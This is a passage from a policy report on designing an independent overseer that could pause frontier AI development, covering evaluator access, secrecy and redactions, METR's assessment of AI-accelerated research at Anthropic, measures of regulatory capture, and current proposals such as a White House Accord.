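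The law should let any employee or contractor give the overseer any information relevant to a trigger, whatever their contract says. Since the overseer would have its own duty of secrecy, talking to it could not count as a leak. Staff would then not have to guess whether they were allowed to speak, and a company would have no reason to investigate who had spoken to the overseer. Interviews should exclude managers and company lawyers, and the overseer should choose some interviewees at random, so that being interviewed doesn't mark anyone as a critic.

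### Keeping the developers' secrets

Developers will resist giving the overseer their private information if it leaks. An overseer holding the private information of five competitors would be a target for thieves, hostile governments and the competitors themselves. Bank supervision had such a leak in 2014, when a former New York Fed examiner who had moved to Goldman Sachs obtained confidential documents from a friend still at the Fed and used them in his new job. Both men pleaded guilty to a crime, and Goldman paid penalties of more than $86 million.

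METR limits how much each staff member knows. As of February 2026, its policy sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a company shares an unreleased model, METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who evaluate it can see its outputs. New staff practise answering awkward questions, because even confirming that METR does *not* have access to a model can reveal something. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses.

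Under the same policy, staff should not comment on developers based on private information, and should avoid sweeping criticism of a company except in official statements. This is a sensible way to prevent leaks, but it can also keep an expert from correcting a misleading public claim. An overseer with similar rules would need a quick way to issue such corrections officially.

Despite good rules, METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it disclosed in August (METR 2026). In March attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. A researcher with no access to sensitive data had left the key on a personal server, where a fault had switched off the login check. Over three weeks the attackers used computing credits worth about $600,000. METR did not notice, partly because it often runs very large tests and partly because the credits were free, so there was no bill or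 spending limit to alert it.

The May incident could have been more serious. While METR was under attack from people who may have been looking for access to frontier models, it accidentally exposed a database that was supposed to hold no sensitive data but contained some outputs from restricted models. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or seen any private data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that METR has since moved its public services to separate systems, hired a security lead and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys.

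METR deserves credit for publishing all this, and developers have had worse breaches. But an overseer with legal access to every frontier developer would attract much more determined attackers. It would need a large security team from its first day, which is another reason for a budget in the hundreds of millions.

The overseer can also reduce what there is to steal by leaving most of the evidence at the developer. The METR team at Anthropic already works on company equipment. But the developer could then alter or delete files and see which ones the overseer's examiners open. To detect changes, the overseer could require the developer to send it a cryptographic hash of each log every day. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone edits a single letter. The hash reveals nothing useful about the log's contents, but if an examiner later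 opens the log and calculates a different hash, someone has changed the file. To keep its inquiries private, the overseer could read the files on its own computers, kept in a locked room at the developer's offices with no outside connection.

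## Publishing findings that the developer would rather withhold

An overseer that can read all of a developer's logs can still fail the public if the developer controls what it publishes. In the late 1980s the maker of Synthroid, a thyroid drug, paid Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with three cheaper rivals. By 1990 Dong had found all four equivalent. Her contract barred publication without the company's written consent. In January 1995, shortly before *JAMA* was due to print the paper, she withdrew it because the university would not defend her in court. The company published its own critique of her data. The paper appeared in 1997, and Dong and her colleagues estimated that switching to the cheaper drugs could save American patients $356 million a year.

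### The terms that decide what the public learns

Dong's contract gave the company a veto, the power to block a report altogether. A redaction right is weaker because it only lets a developer remove information before publication. A developer may also be able to delay a report, respond to it publicly, or leave an assessment partway through without anyone announcing it. The assessor's main protection against all this is the right to say that the developer removed something.

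If a company releases a new model every few months, a finding it holds back for that long will describe a model it has already replaced. Software security has a good rule for limiting such delays. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes it whether or not the maker is ready. An AI overseer could allow a much shorter delay, perhaps a week to close a security hole, as long as it set the limit beforehand.

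A right of reply makes a report more accurate, because the developer knows its own systems and will catch mistakes. But the assessor may quietly soften its findings in response. International rules on air accidents deal with this risk fairly well. The country that leads an investigation sends its draft to the other countries involved, such as the one where the aircraft was built, and they usually have 60 days to comment. The lead country must either amend the report or, if the commenting countries ask, attach their comments to it. When Ethiopia's final report on the second 737 MAX crash left out the latest American comments in 2022, the American investigators published them on their own website.

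METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review to cover the expected changes. It published both reviews and recommended the original, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

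### From informal pilots to late 2026

In its early work with developers, METR tested GPT-4 and an early version of Claude under nondisclosure agreements, with no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. It never tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released. METR later said that nobody should consider this work an audit of either model, and described it as informal pilots or research collaborations.

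In 2025 METR published a detailed report on OpenAI's GPT-5, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve it first. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the published version left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. The list is reassuring, and letting METR publish it did OpenAI no harm.

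The terms have improved since then:

| Arrangement | Can the company block the report? | What can it remove? | Can the assessor say so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's early pilots | Yes | Everything | No agreed right |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | No, but it can leave silently | Its own non-public information | Yes |
| METR's study of Anthropic, November 2026 | No | Any non-public information | Yes, and whether findings depended on it |
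| OpenAI's embedded assessors, November 2026 | No, but it can ask for a delay | Confidential information | Apollo Research may explain the limits on its work |

Anthropic's terms for the six METR employees now in its offices allow only narrow redactions. Their reports should be fuller than the November study, but "narrow" is also open to interpretation, and Anthropic will interpret it first.

### The option to leave silently

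The Frontier Risk Report covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of them had the right to approve the final text, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

However, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without explanation before approving the use of its private information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so readers were not told about every interesting supporting detail that the companies removed.

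Drug trials show how much withholding findings can distort the evidence. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in print. The other 36 included 22 that never appeared and 11 that appeared in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who relied on journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the figure from the FDA's reviews was 51%. Leading medical journals now refuse to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients.

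An AI overseer could adopt that rule by announcing which companies it is assessing before it starts. A company that withdrew would then have to explain why, and the overseer could publish the date it withdrew.

METR acknowledged that its dependence on good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and some smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

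Careful authors leave out claims that are hard to defend, but they may not hold claims that flatter the developer to the same standard, and a reader cannot tell whether they did. METR deserves credit for disclosing this problem, but an overseer of pauses should not have it at all. If the law guarantees its access, the overseer can annoy the companies without losing it.

### A rehearsal for a pause judgement

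METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic comes closest to what an overseer would do if research speed served as a pause trigger. Anthropic's July 2026 policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which has two conditions, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models' capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work. The cause must also plausibly be AI's automation of research, rather than more computing power or other inputs.

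In its public risk report in August, Anthropic called the speed-up significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, and one indicator in it implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases fit a figure of 1.97, but only "less than two" sounds as though nothing has happened yet.

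METR's small team finished its eleven weeks inside Anthropic on 29 October. A week later, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. By then Anthropic had written in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. An overseer would have had to decide whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and that decision would have determined whether the company's work was halted.

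### Three kinds of speed

People who argue about whether AI has "doubled the pace" may be talking about different things: how fast individual researchers work, how fast the whole research effort moves, or how fast the models improve.

The figures for individuals are the largest and least reliable. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a note on Anthropic's code output, METR (2026) gave several reasons why counting code could overstate the gain. AI may write far more lines than a person would for the same job, and it helps most with low-value programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Some researchers may also produce code because they enjoy it.

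Even when AI makes individuals faster, a project speeds up by less if other parts of it can't go faster. Suppose half of the time spent on an experiment goes on work that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on waiting for chips. The experiment now takes 1/2 + 1/24 of its old time, or about 54%, so it is 1.85 times as fast. If AI speeds up work that took 60% of the time instead, the experiment is 2.2 times as fast. The two cases are hard to tell apart in practice, but only the second exceeds a threshold of a twofold speedup.

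Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that METR's figure understates AI's effect. Model improvement depends on computing power and data as well as research, and AI speeds up only the research. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, so research must have sped up by much more than a factor of two for models to improve twice as fast. The logic is sound if AI caused the whole acceleration. But METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, less than Linch's "almost all", and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

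*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's 80% figure to estimate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. One way to get 1.7 is to attribute 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. A small difference in a trigger's wording could decide whether a company has to stop. A trigger of "twice as fast because of AI" would not have gone off at 1.7, but Anthropic's probably would have, because it requires only that total progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause.

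### How the method moves the estimate

METR's public evidence relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines test results into one score. Bot Mutiny reports METR's main result that since October 2025 the scores had risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choices METR had to make before fitting a line to the scores.

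Those choices affect the estimate more than the interval indicates. Under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

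The estimate also depends on which models are included and how they are dated. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each model from when most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could compare unreleased models with released ones. Anthropic's models had also improved relatively slowly for a while before late 2025, which could make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

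| Evidence | What it measures | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Speed of research | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Speed of research | Just below 2, plausibly above |
| Scores without the newest internal models | Growth in capability | About 1.7 |
| Scores with them | Growth in capability | 1.9 |
| The same scores under other assumptions | Growth in capability | 1.1 to 2.9 |
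| Scores for all developers' models | Growth in capability | 1.4 |
| METR's judgement from all its evidence | Growth in capability | About 2 |
| The part that AI explains | Growth in capability | About 1.7 |

An honest analyst could defend almost any row in this table, so a dishonest one could pick whichever method gave the convenient answer. The agreement that sets the trigger therefore has to specify the index, the baseline period, the statistical method and how to treat internal models before anyone has seen the data.

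### What a reader could check

Besides test scores, METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and computing power, as well as forecasts for a future model. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its broad conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

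A careful reader could therefore see from the public score analysis how much it depended on method, but could not check why METR's overall judgement was close to two. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis matters a great deal for a pause because it bears on whether the acceleration will continue or soon end.

Mowshowitz infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. This is possible, but METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. METR's team also wasn't unanimous about the main estimate, and outsiders can't judge whether the majority or the dissenters had the better argument without seeing what they disagreed about. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement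 "much more than would be ideal".

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published in September, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. If they publish only verdicts, nobody can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company can hire a friendly one without attracting attention. Publishing the evidence also lets other developers learn from it and brings in scientists who have less to gain from rapid AI development. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some trade secrets, but she thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came close to the ideal because a careful reader could interpret it about as well as she could. The November study did not meet that standard.

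### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic told METR that it had redacted confidential details to avoid helping competitors move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his worry about "handing out a road map for others to go faster". He also said that the study was separate from the embedded evaluations Anthropic has promised, and that it showed why those evaluations are a good idea.

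Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. A study that explains what speeds up AI research could help others speed it up, so publishing it could make a pause more urgent. Anthropic has also argued that some safety information could help malicious actors. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's lead and spare it awkward questions, and outsiders can't separate these motives. METR reported Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it.

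The redactions also covered numbers that might have revealed little about how Anthropic does its research. METR told readers that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", but the redactions limited how precisely METR could give its own estimates. Competitors might learn something from a more precise figure, but the public would learn more, especially if development had to stop when acceleration reached a level of two.

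### Who else could read the full report

The simplest remedy is to give the unredacted report to a government body. Anthropic has already refused one such request. In a letter to a House of Commons committee, White (2026) said the material was too sensitive, but called the resulting lack of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the company, and a subpoena would be harder to refuse.

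However, a legislature is a poor place to keep a technical secret. Its members have political reasons to quote the most dramatic passages, and few have the training to interpret a pretraining curve. A technical agency would do better on both counts, but its staff may answer to ministers who want a particular result. Each extra copy also gives thieves another target. METR had two security incidents in 2026, which it treated as near misses, even though it has much more practice than most public bodies at protecting such material. The agency's experts should therefore read the report at the developer's offices instead of taking a copy away. They could then publicly confirm or dispute METR's conclusion, which would have helped readers in November.

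A second reviewer with the same access could do more by checking the analysis itself. METR has played a similar role for Anthropic's publications. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also discussed the redactions for the public version. A reviewer who sees both versions can say whether the cuts make a report misleading without revealing what was cut.

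A reviewer also needs permission to look at what the company left out entirely, because a company could otherwise avoid a check on its redactions by never putting the sensitive material in the draft. In its updated review of the February 2026 report on automated research, METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions. METR also did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave out the internal evidence behind the report.

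The second reviewer should analyse the data before seeing the first reviewer's answer. In a study published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same football data and asked whether referees showed more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If two analysts of Anthropic's data had separately reached 1.9 and 1.2, the public would have learned how much the estimate depended on the analyst without seeing any of the secret figures. The overseer should choose the second reviewer, preferably from another field, because a colleague who shares the first reviewer's assumptions will probably repeat the same mistakes.

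### An arbiter for redactions

Neither remedy gives the public more evidence. That requires someone other than the developer to decide what stays secret. American law has a precedent, which is that people who fail to get a classified document declassified can eventually appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. The panel has released at least part of what the agency withheld in most of the documents it has decided on since 1996. People probably appeal the most doubtful refusals, so agencies may be wrong less often overall. Still, the record suggests that people who hold secrets withhold more than they need to.

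An arbiter for AI would need technical staff who could tell whether information is a trade secret or merely embarrassing to the developer. The developer would have to justify each redaction separately, and the arbiter would ask whether a less drastic change would be enough. For example, a rounded figure or an index that starts at 100 can show how fast something is growing without revealing its level. The arbiter would also need to rule within a few days, so that the developer couldn't use a weak secrecy claim to cause a long delay. If the arbiter missed the deadline, the overseer would publish its verdict and hold back only the disputed passages.

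Redactions should also expire. The Federal Reserve publishes full transcripts of its interest-rate meetings after about five years, when they can no longer move markets. AI research methods go out of date sooner, so it might be enough to withhold most of them for a year. The developer could ask the arbiter for an extension if a passage would still help a competitor or an attacker. Late publication can't change a decision about a pause, but it gives evaluators a reason to be careful, since other scientists will eventually see their work.

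### A verdict with stated confidence

Even if some evidence stays secret, the developer should not be able to redact the overseer's verdict. The overseer would publish whether the trigger for a pause had been met, how confident it was, and how much evidence the agreement required. Publishing only "not yet by a factor of 2" would leave out the overseer's confidence and the required level of evidence.

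In a rough example based on METR's public figures, the middle estimate is 1.9 and the upper end of the 95% interval is 2.8. If errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation above the middle is (ln 2.8 − ln 1.9)/1.96, or about 0.198. The threshold of two is ln 2 − ln 1.9, or 0.051, above the middle, which is about 0.26 standard deviations. The chance that the true factor is above two is therefore about 40%. Development would continue under an agreement that requires a pause when the threshold has more likely than not been crossed, but would stop under one that requires a pause when the chance reaches 25%.

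The 40% is too precise, because it doesn't account for the choices of method that moved METR's estimate between 1.1 and 2.9. But an overseer that had to publish such a number would also have to explain how it had allowed for those choices. It could give two probabilities, one based on the public evidence alone and one based on everything it had seen. If these were 40% and 70%, readers would know that the conclusion depended on the secret evidence and that a second reviewer should examine that evidence closely. If they were 40% and 45%, the redactions would matter much less.

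A verdict on a listed company would move its share price, so a week's notice of the kind METR gave in the Frontier Risk Report would give the developer's staff valuable inside information. Britain's statistics office stopped giving ministers early access to its figures in 2017, partly to protect public trust in the figures. An overseer can let a developer check the factual sections for errors beforehand, but it should release the verdict to the company and the public at the same time, while markets are closed.

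## Checking whether the overseer is still independent

An overseer could promptly publish every verdict, with its evidence and its confidence, while its judgement gradually came to favour a developer or a government. Its charter would stay the same. Researchers studying regulators and central banks have found that such documents reveal surprisingly little about how independent these bodies actually are.

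### What written rules predict

In *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, Gilardi (2005) scored the independence of regulators in 17 countries and seven sectors. A regulator scores higher on this index if its head serves a long term and is hard to dismiss, and if its money does not come from the government. Scoring a statute takes judgement, and Eijffinger and de Haan show in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* that indexes with a common origin differ strikingly on some central banks.

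Actual independence is harder to measure than formal independence, because informal contact, such as a minister's phone call, is not always recorded. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, rely on signs such as how often people move between the regulator, politics and industry, how often these groups are in contact, and who influences the regulator's budget. Among 16 European regulators, formal independence explained only about 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians. Even that could be chance, though 16 cases are too few to rule out a moderate relation. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was less so.

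Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used a larger sample and simpler signs of independence. They collected the dates of 321 chief executives at 87 western European agencies, then calculated how often the chief changed and how often this happened within six months of a change of government. A measure combining the two had almost no correlation with formal independence (0.03). Formal and actual independence were related only when Hanretty and Koop allowed for other influences, such as the strength of the rule of law and the number of parties or institutions that could block a government's plans. An agency with one standard deviation more formal independence then had about a quarter of a standard deviation more actual independence. The effect of the rule of law was more than twice as large. When they counted changes within nine or twelve months instead of six, they could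 no longer confidently distinguish the effect of formal independence from chance.

The idea of counting departures came from research on central banks. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) suspected that independence declines seriously once governors stay in office for less than about four or five years, because a governor who will probably leave before the government does is easier to influence. Argentine law gave governors four-year terms, but by tradition they offered to resign whenever the government or the finance minister changed. Between 1950 and 1989 they stayed about 13 months on average. Across the sample of up to 72 countries, turnover had practically no relation to legal independence.

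Turnover can make a central bank look more or less independent than it is. Some governors keep their jobs for decades by being obedient, which Cukierman and colleagues thought was probably true of Iceland, Denmark, Norway and Britain. Others lose their jobs because prices are rising. *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose their Job?* (2007) found this pattern in data on 137 countries and concluded that turnover is a poor indicator of independence.

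Governments can also get what they want without dismissing anyone. Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan, in *Populism and central bank independence*, found that when populism rose within a country, the law protecting its central bank tended to weaken, but governors were no more likely to lose their jobs early. They suggest that pressure may make dismissal unnecessary. So if every member of an AI overseer serves a full term, that is only weak evidence of independence.

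Strong legal protection may encourage politicians to interfere earlier, when they choose the members. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examines the party ties of more than 700 senior appointees at western European regulators. In the fifth of cases with the least formal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the most. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) examines 317 appointments of central bank governors in 57 countries. Legal reforms did not lead to more independent governors, and where the bank had gained control of monetary policy, reforms meant to shield governors were associated with more political appointments.

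These are correlations, and an appointee who belongs to a party may still judge fairly. But a minister who can't remove an official for ten years has a strong reason to choose an ally. Long single terms would protect an AI overseer's members once they are appointed, but would also give politicians more reason to fight over each appointment.

### Signs that outsiders can track

Since any one indicator is easy to misread, an overseer should publish several, starting before anyone suspects it of anything.

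How often the overseer finds against developers may reveal little about its independence, though people will look at that first. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court meets in secret to rule on government requests for surveillance, and it usually hears only the government's side. Clarke (2014), in *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, reports that it denied 11 of 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012. Ordinary courts may be no stricter. emptywheel's *Confirmed* (2017) compared the first full year of official figures for both and found that the surveillance court denied 8 of 1,485 applications, while state and federal courts denied 2 of 3,170 wiretap requests.

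Government lawyers may also fix or drop weak requests after talking to the court's staff, so a commentator in Lawfare suggested counting the applications that changed in this way. An AI developer might likewise add a safeguard as soon as the overseer asks an awkward question, and a count of verdicts would not include that success. The overseer should log such changes and what prompted them.

An honest overseer can still approve whatever it is told, and its approval rate won't reveal the problem. In 2020 the Justice Department's inspector general compared 25 surveillance court applications with the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all of them. The department later judged that few of the errors were important, but the court could not have found them by reading the applications.

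Drafts that soften after a company comments on them are another warning sign. Some softening is normal even when the overseer is honest, because a company will point out mistakes that hurt it and has little reason to mention those that help it. The overseer should keep both versions and record the evidence behind each change. If the verdict became milder and the company supplied no new evidence, the overseer should explain why.

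Staff who leave for a developer may simply be good at a rare job. Checking whether they cleared their future employer more often than colleagues did in similar cases is more informative than counting departures. With a technical staff of 100, only a few may leave for developers each year, so a meaningful comparison would take several years.

The overseer should also publish how many days developers take to answer its requests for access. Delays may mean that a developer is obstructing it, or that the request was vague or involved sensitive files. Very quick answers can be a bad sign too, because the overseer may be asking only for what the developer is happy to provide. The overseer should therefore also publish the number and type of its requests.

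A second assessor will sometimes disagree with the overseer, since the evidence about AI is often ambiguous. But if the second assessor almost always sees more danger, the overseer may no longer be independent. If disagreements were honest and equally likely to go either way, the second assessor would see more danger in at least nine of ten disagreements only about 1% of the time. If the two never disagree, they may have the same blind spots.

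### Twenty clearances in a row

Suppose an independent overseer would find a trigger met in 10% of its reviews, and a captured one never would. Before seeing any verdicts, a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the overseer is captured. The overseer then clears 20 models in a row.

An independent overseer would do this with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, while a captured one would be certain to. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the new probability of capture is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.12), or about 67%. It has risen from 20% even though the overseer has made no identifiable mistake.

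The answer depends heavily on how common real triggers are:

| Reviews in which an independent overseer would find a trigger met | Chance that it clears 20 in a row | Suspicion of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 67% |
| 5% | 36% | 41% |
| 2% | 67% | 27% |
| 1% | 82% | 23% |

If the true rate is 2%, raising the suspicion to 67% would take about 104 clearances in a row. An overseer that reviewed five developers every quarter would need more than five years to issue that many. Nobody knows the true rate, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the same record is worrying.

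The calculation also assumes that the outcomes of reviews are unrelated. But successive models from one company share training methods and safeguards, so if one is safe, the next probably is too. A run of 20 clearances is therefore weaker evidence than the table indicates.

One finding against a developer shouldn't reassure anyone much either. A captured overseer might occasionally rule against a small company to look tough. Suppose it did so in 2% of reviews, while an independent overseer ruled against developers in 10%. Each would have about a 27% chance of making exactly one adverse finding in 20 reviews, so a reader who had put the chance of capture at 20% would have no reason to change that estimate.

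An overseer that always raises the alarm needs the same scrutiny, because campaigners, a rival developer or a hostile government may have captured it. If a reader starts with a 20% suspicion that the overseer will declare every trigger met, two alarms in a row can increase that suspicion to 96%. This assumes that an independent overseer would declare a trigger met 10% of the time and that its decisions are unrelated, so it would raise two alarms in a row only 1% of the time. But a real danger that nobody has fixed will probably show up in the next model too. If an honest first alarm had an 80% chance of leading to a second, the suspicion would rise only to 76%. Outsiders would have to examine the evidence behind the alarms to know whether the overseer had been captured or the danger was real.

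Testing an overseer with planted cases could show whether it is still independent sooner than waiting for years of verdicts. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. Testers could give an AI overseer's examiners disguised records from a model that clearly meets a trigger for a pause. However, convincing records would be hard to fake, and a captured overseer that recognised the test could judge it honestly because no company's money was at stake.

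### Who could check the overseer

Without outside review, a weak overseer can go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Georgiou (2022) quotes a commission on Cyprus's banking crisis, which found that nobody had independently assessed the central bank's supervision and that banks had faced no serious challenge "until it was too late". Reviewers can also be captured, so an overseer needs several kinds of reviewer who depend on different people.

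An inspector general investigates a public body from inside it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general exposed the commission's concern for the finances of the company operating the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. That office costs roughly 2% of the commission's budget. For an overseer with a budget of $200 million a year, the same share would be $4 million. An inspector general can read internal emails and question staff, which most outsiders can't do, but may have to rely on the overseer's own experts to interpret a technical dispute.

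Inspectors general also depend on whoever can dismiss them. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them. In September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice and reasons, but did not reinstate those who had sued.

Foreign regulators are harder for a president to dismiss. The International Atomic Energy Agency organises missions in which senior regulators from several countries spend about two weeks examining another country's nuclear regulator against international standards. The host has to invite them and spends months preparing a self-assessment. The reviewers know the work well, but they have reasons to soften their criticism, because they belong to the same profession and their hosts' colleagues may later review their own agencies.

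A mission to Japan in 2007 judged the nuclear safety agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy arm, which promoted nuclear power, but suggested making that independence clearer in law. After the Fukushima disaster in 2011, a commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator. The mission had not uncovered this collusion in its two weeks of interviews and document review. A similar mission for AI would also face developers' reluctance to show foreign officials their unreleased models.

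Random re-examination tests the judgements themselves, as the back-checks did in Gujarat. It would be easier with AI than with pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and its logs for a second team. Repeating a fifth of the reviews would add about a fifth to their cost. If the overseer wrongly cleared 2 models out of 20 in a year, a second team that re-examined 4 at random and made no mistakes of its own would have about a 37% chance of finding at least one of the errors. Over two such years, the chance would be about 60%.

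The overseer must not know in advance which cases the second team will audit, and the developer must not choose or pay that team. *Introducing Independence to the FISC* (Chin, 2021) proposes similar audits of applications approved by the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, along with a permanent advocate to argue against the government. Chin considers the objections that these changes would slow the court down and make officials less forthcoming. Auditing cases after the verdict avoids most of the delay, and reluctance to share information matters less when the overseer has a legal right to the evidence.

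A rival assessor could review every case in parallel, which would roughly double the cost and the number of people who know the developers' secrets. Rivalry helps only if developers can't choose their assessor. If they can, both assessors have a reason to be lenient, as American savings regulators were when they competed for institutions to supervise. A rival that wants attention or a bigger budget may also exaggerate small disagreements, so its funding should not depend on how often it disagrees.

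Publishing dissents takes very little effort. A member who thinks colleagues have wrongly cleared a model can say so in writing, and outsiders can see whether the same people always lose the argument. But members may also write dissents to impress others, such as a future employer or a campaign they admire.

Too much openness can discourage disagreement. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that Federal Reserve officials voiced less dissent in interest-rate meetings after they learned in 1993 that the public would eventually read the transcripts. An overseer could keep its discussions private for several years but publish each member's vote and any written dissent with the verdict.

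## Judging the arrangements now in place or proposed

No arrangement that governments or developers had set up or proposed by early December 2026 would yet give the public an independent judgement that could stop a training run. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary promises by six companies. SB 315, an Illinois law, will require yearly audits. The American and British governments test models themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. OpenAI has proposed an international body that could pause development, and Britain wants the G20 countries to sign what it calls the Manchester Compact.

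| Arrangement | Who pays | Who appoints | Conflicts barred | Guaranteed access | Who controls publication | Can a finding stop development? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The developer | The developer | Auditor must be "independent" | No | The developer | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | Financial interest in the developer | Yes, for a compliance audit | The developer redacts | No, but the state can seek fines |
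| US government testing | Taxpayers | The administration | Federal ethics rules | No, companies volunteer | The administration | Not formally, though officials have held back releases |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government | Civil service rules | No, companies volunteer | The institute, within its agreements with developers | No |
| FINRA-style body | The industry | Undecided | Undecided | Voluntary at first | Undecided | It might later block US releases |
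| OpenAI's international body | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Yes |
| Manchester Compact | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Not among its stated aims |

The arrangements closest to operating are the weakest, and the only one designed to stop development is the furthest from existing.

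### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page Accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

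The Accord covers training as well as release, which is more than many AI laws do, and it took effect while Congress was deadlocked. But it creates no legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, nobody announced a way to enforce it.

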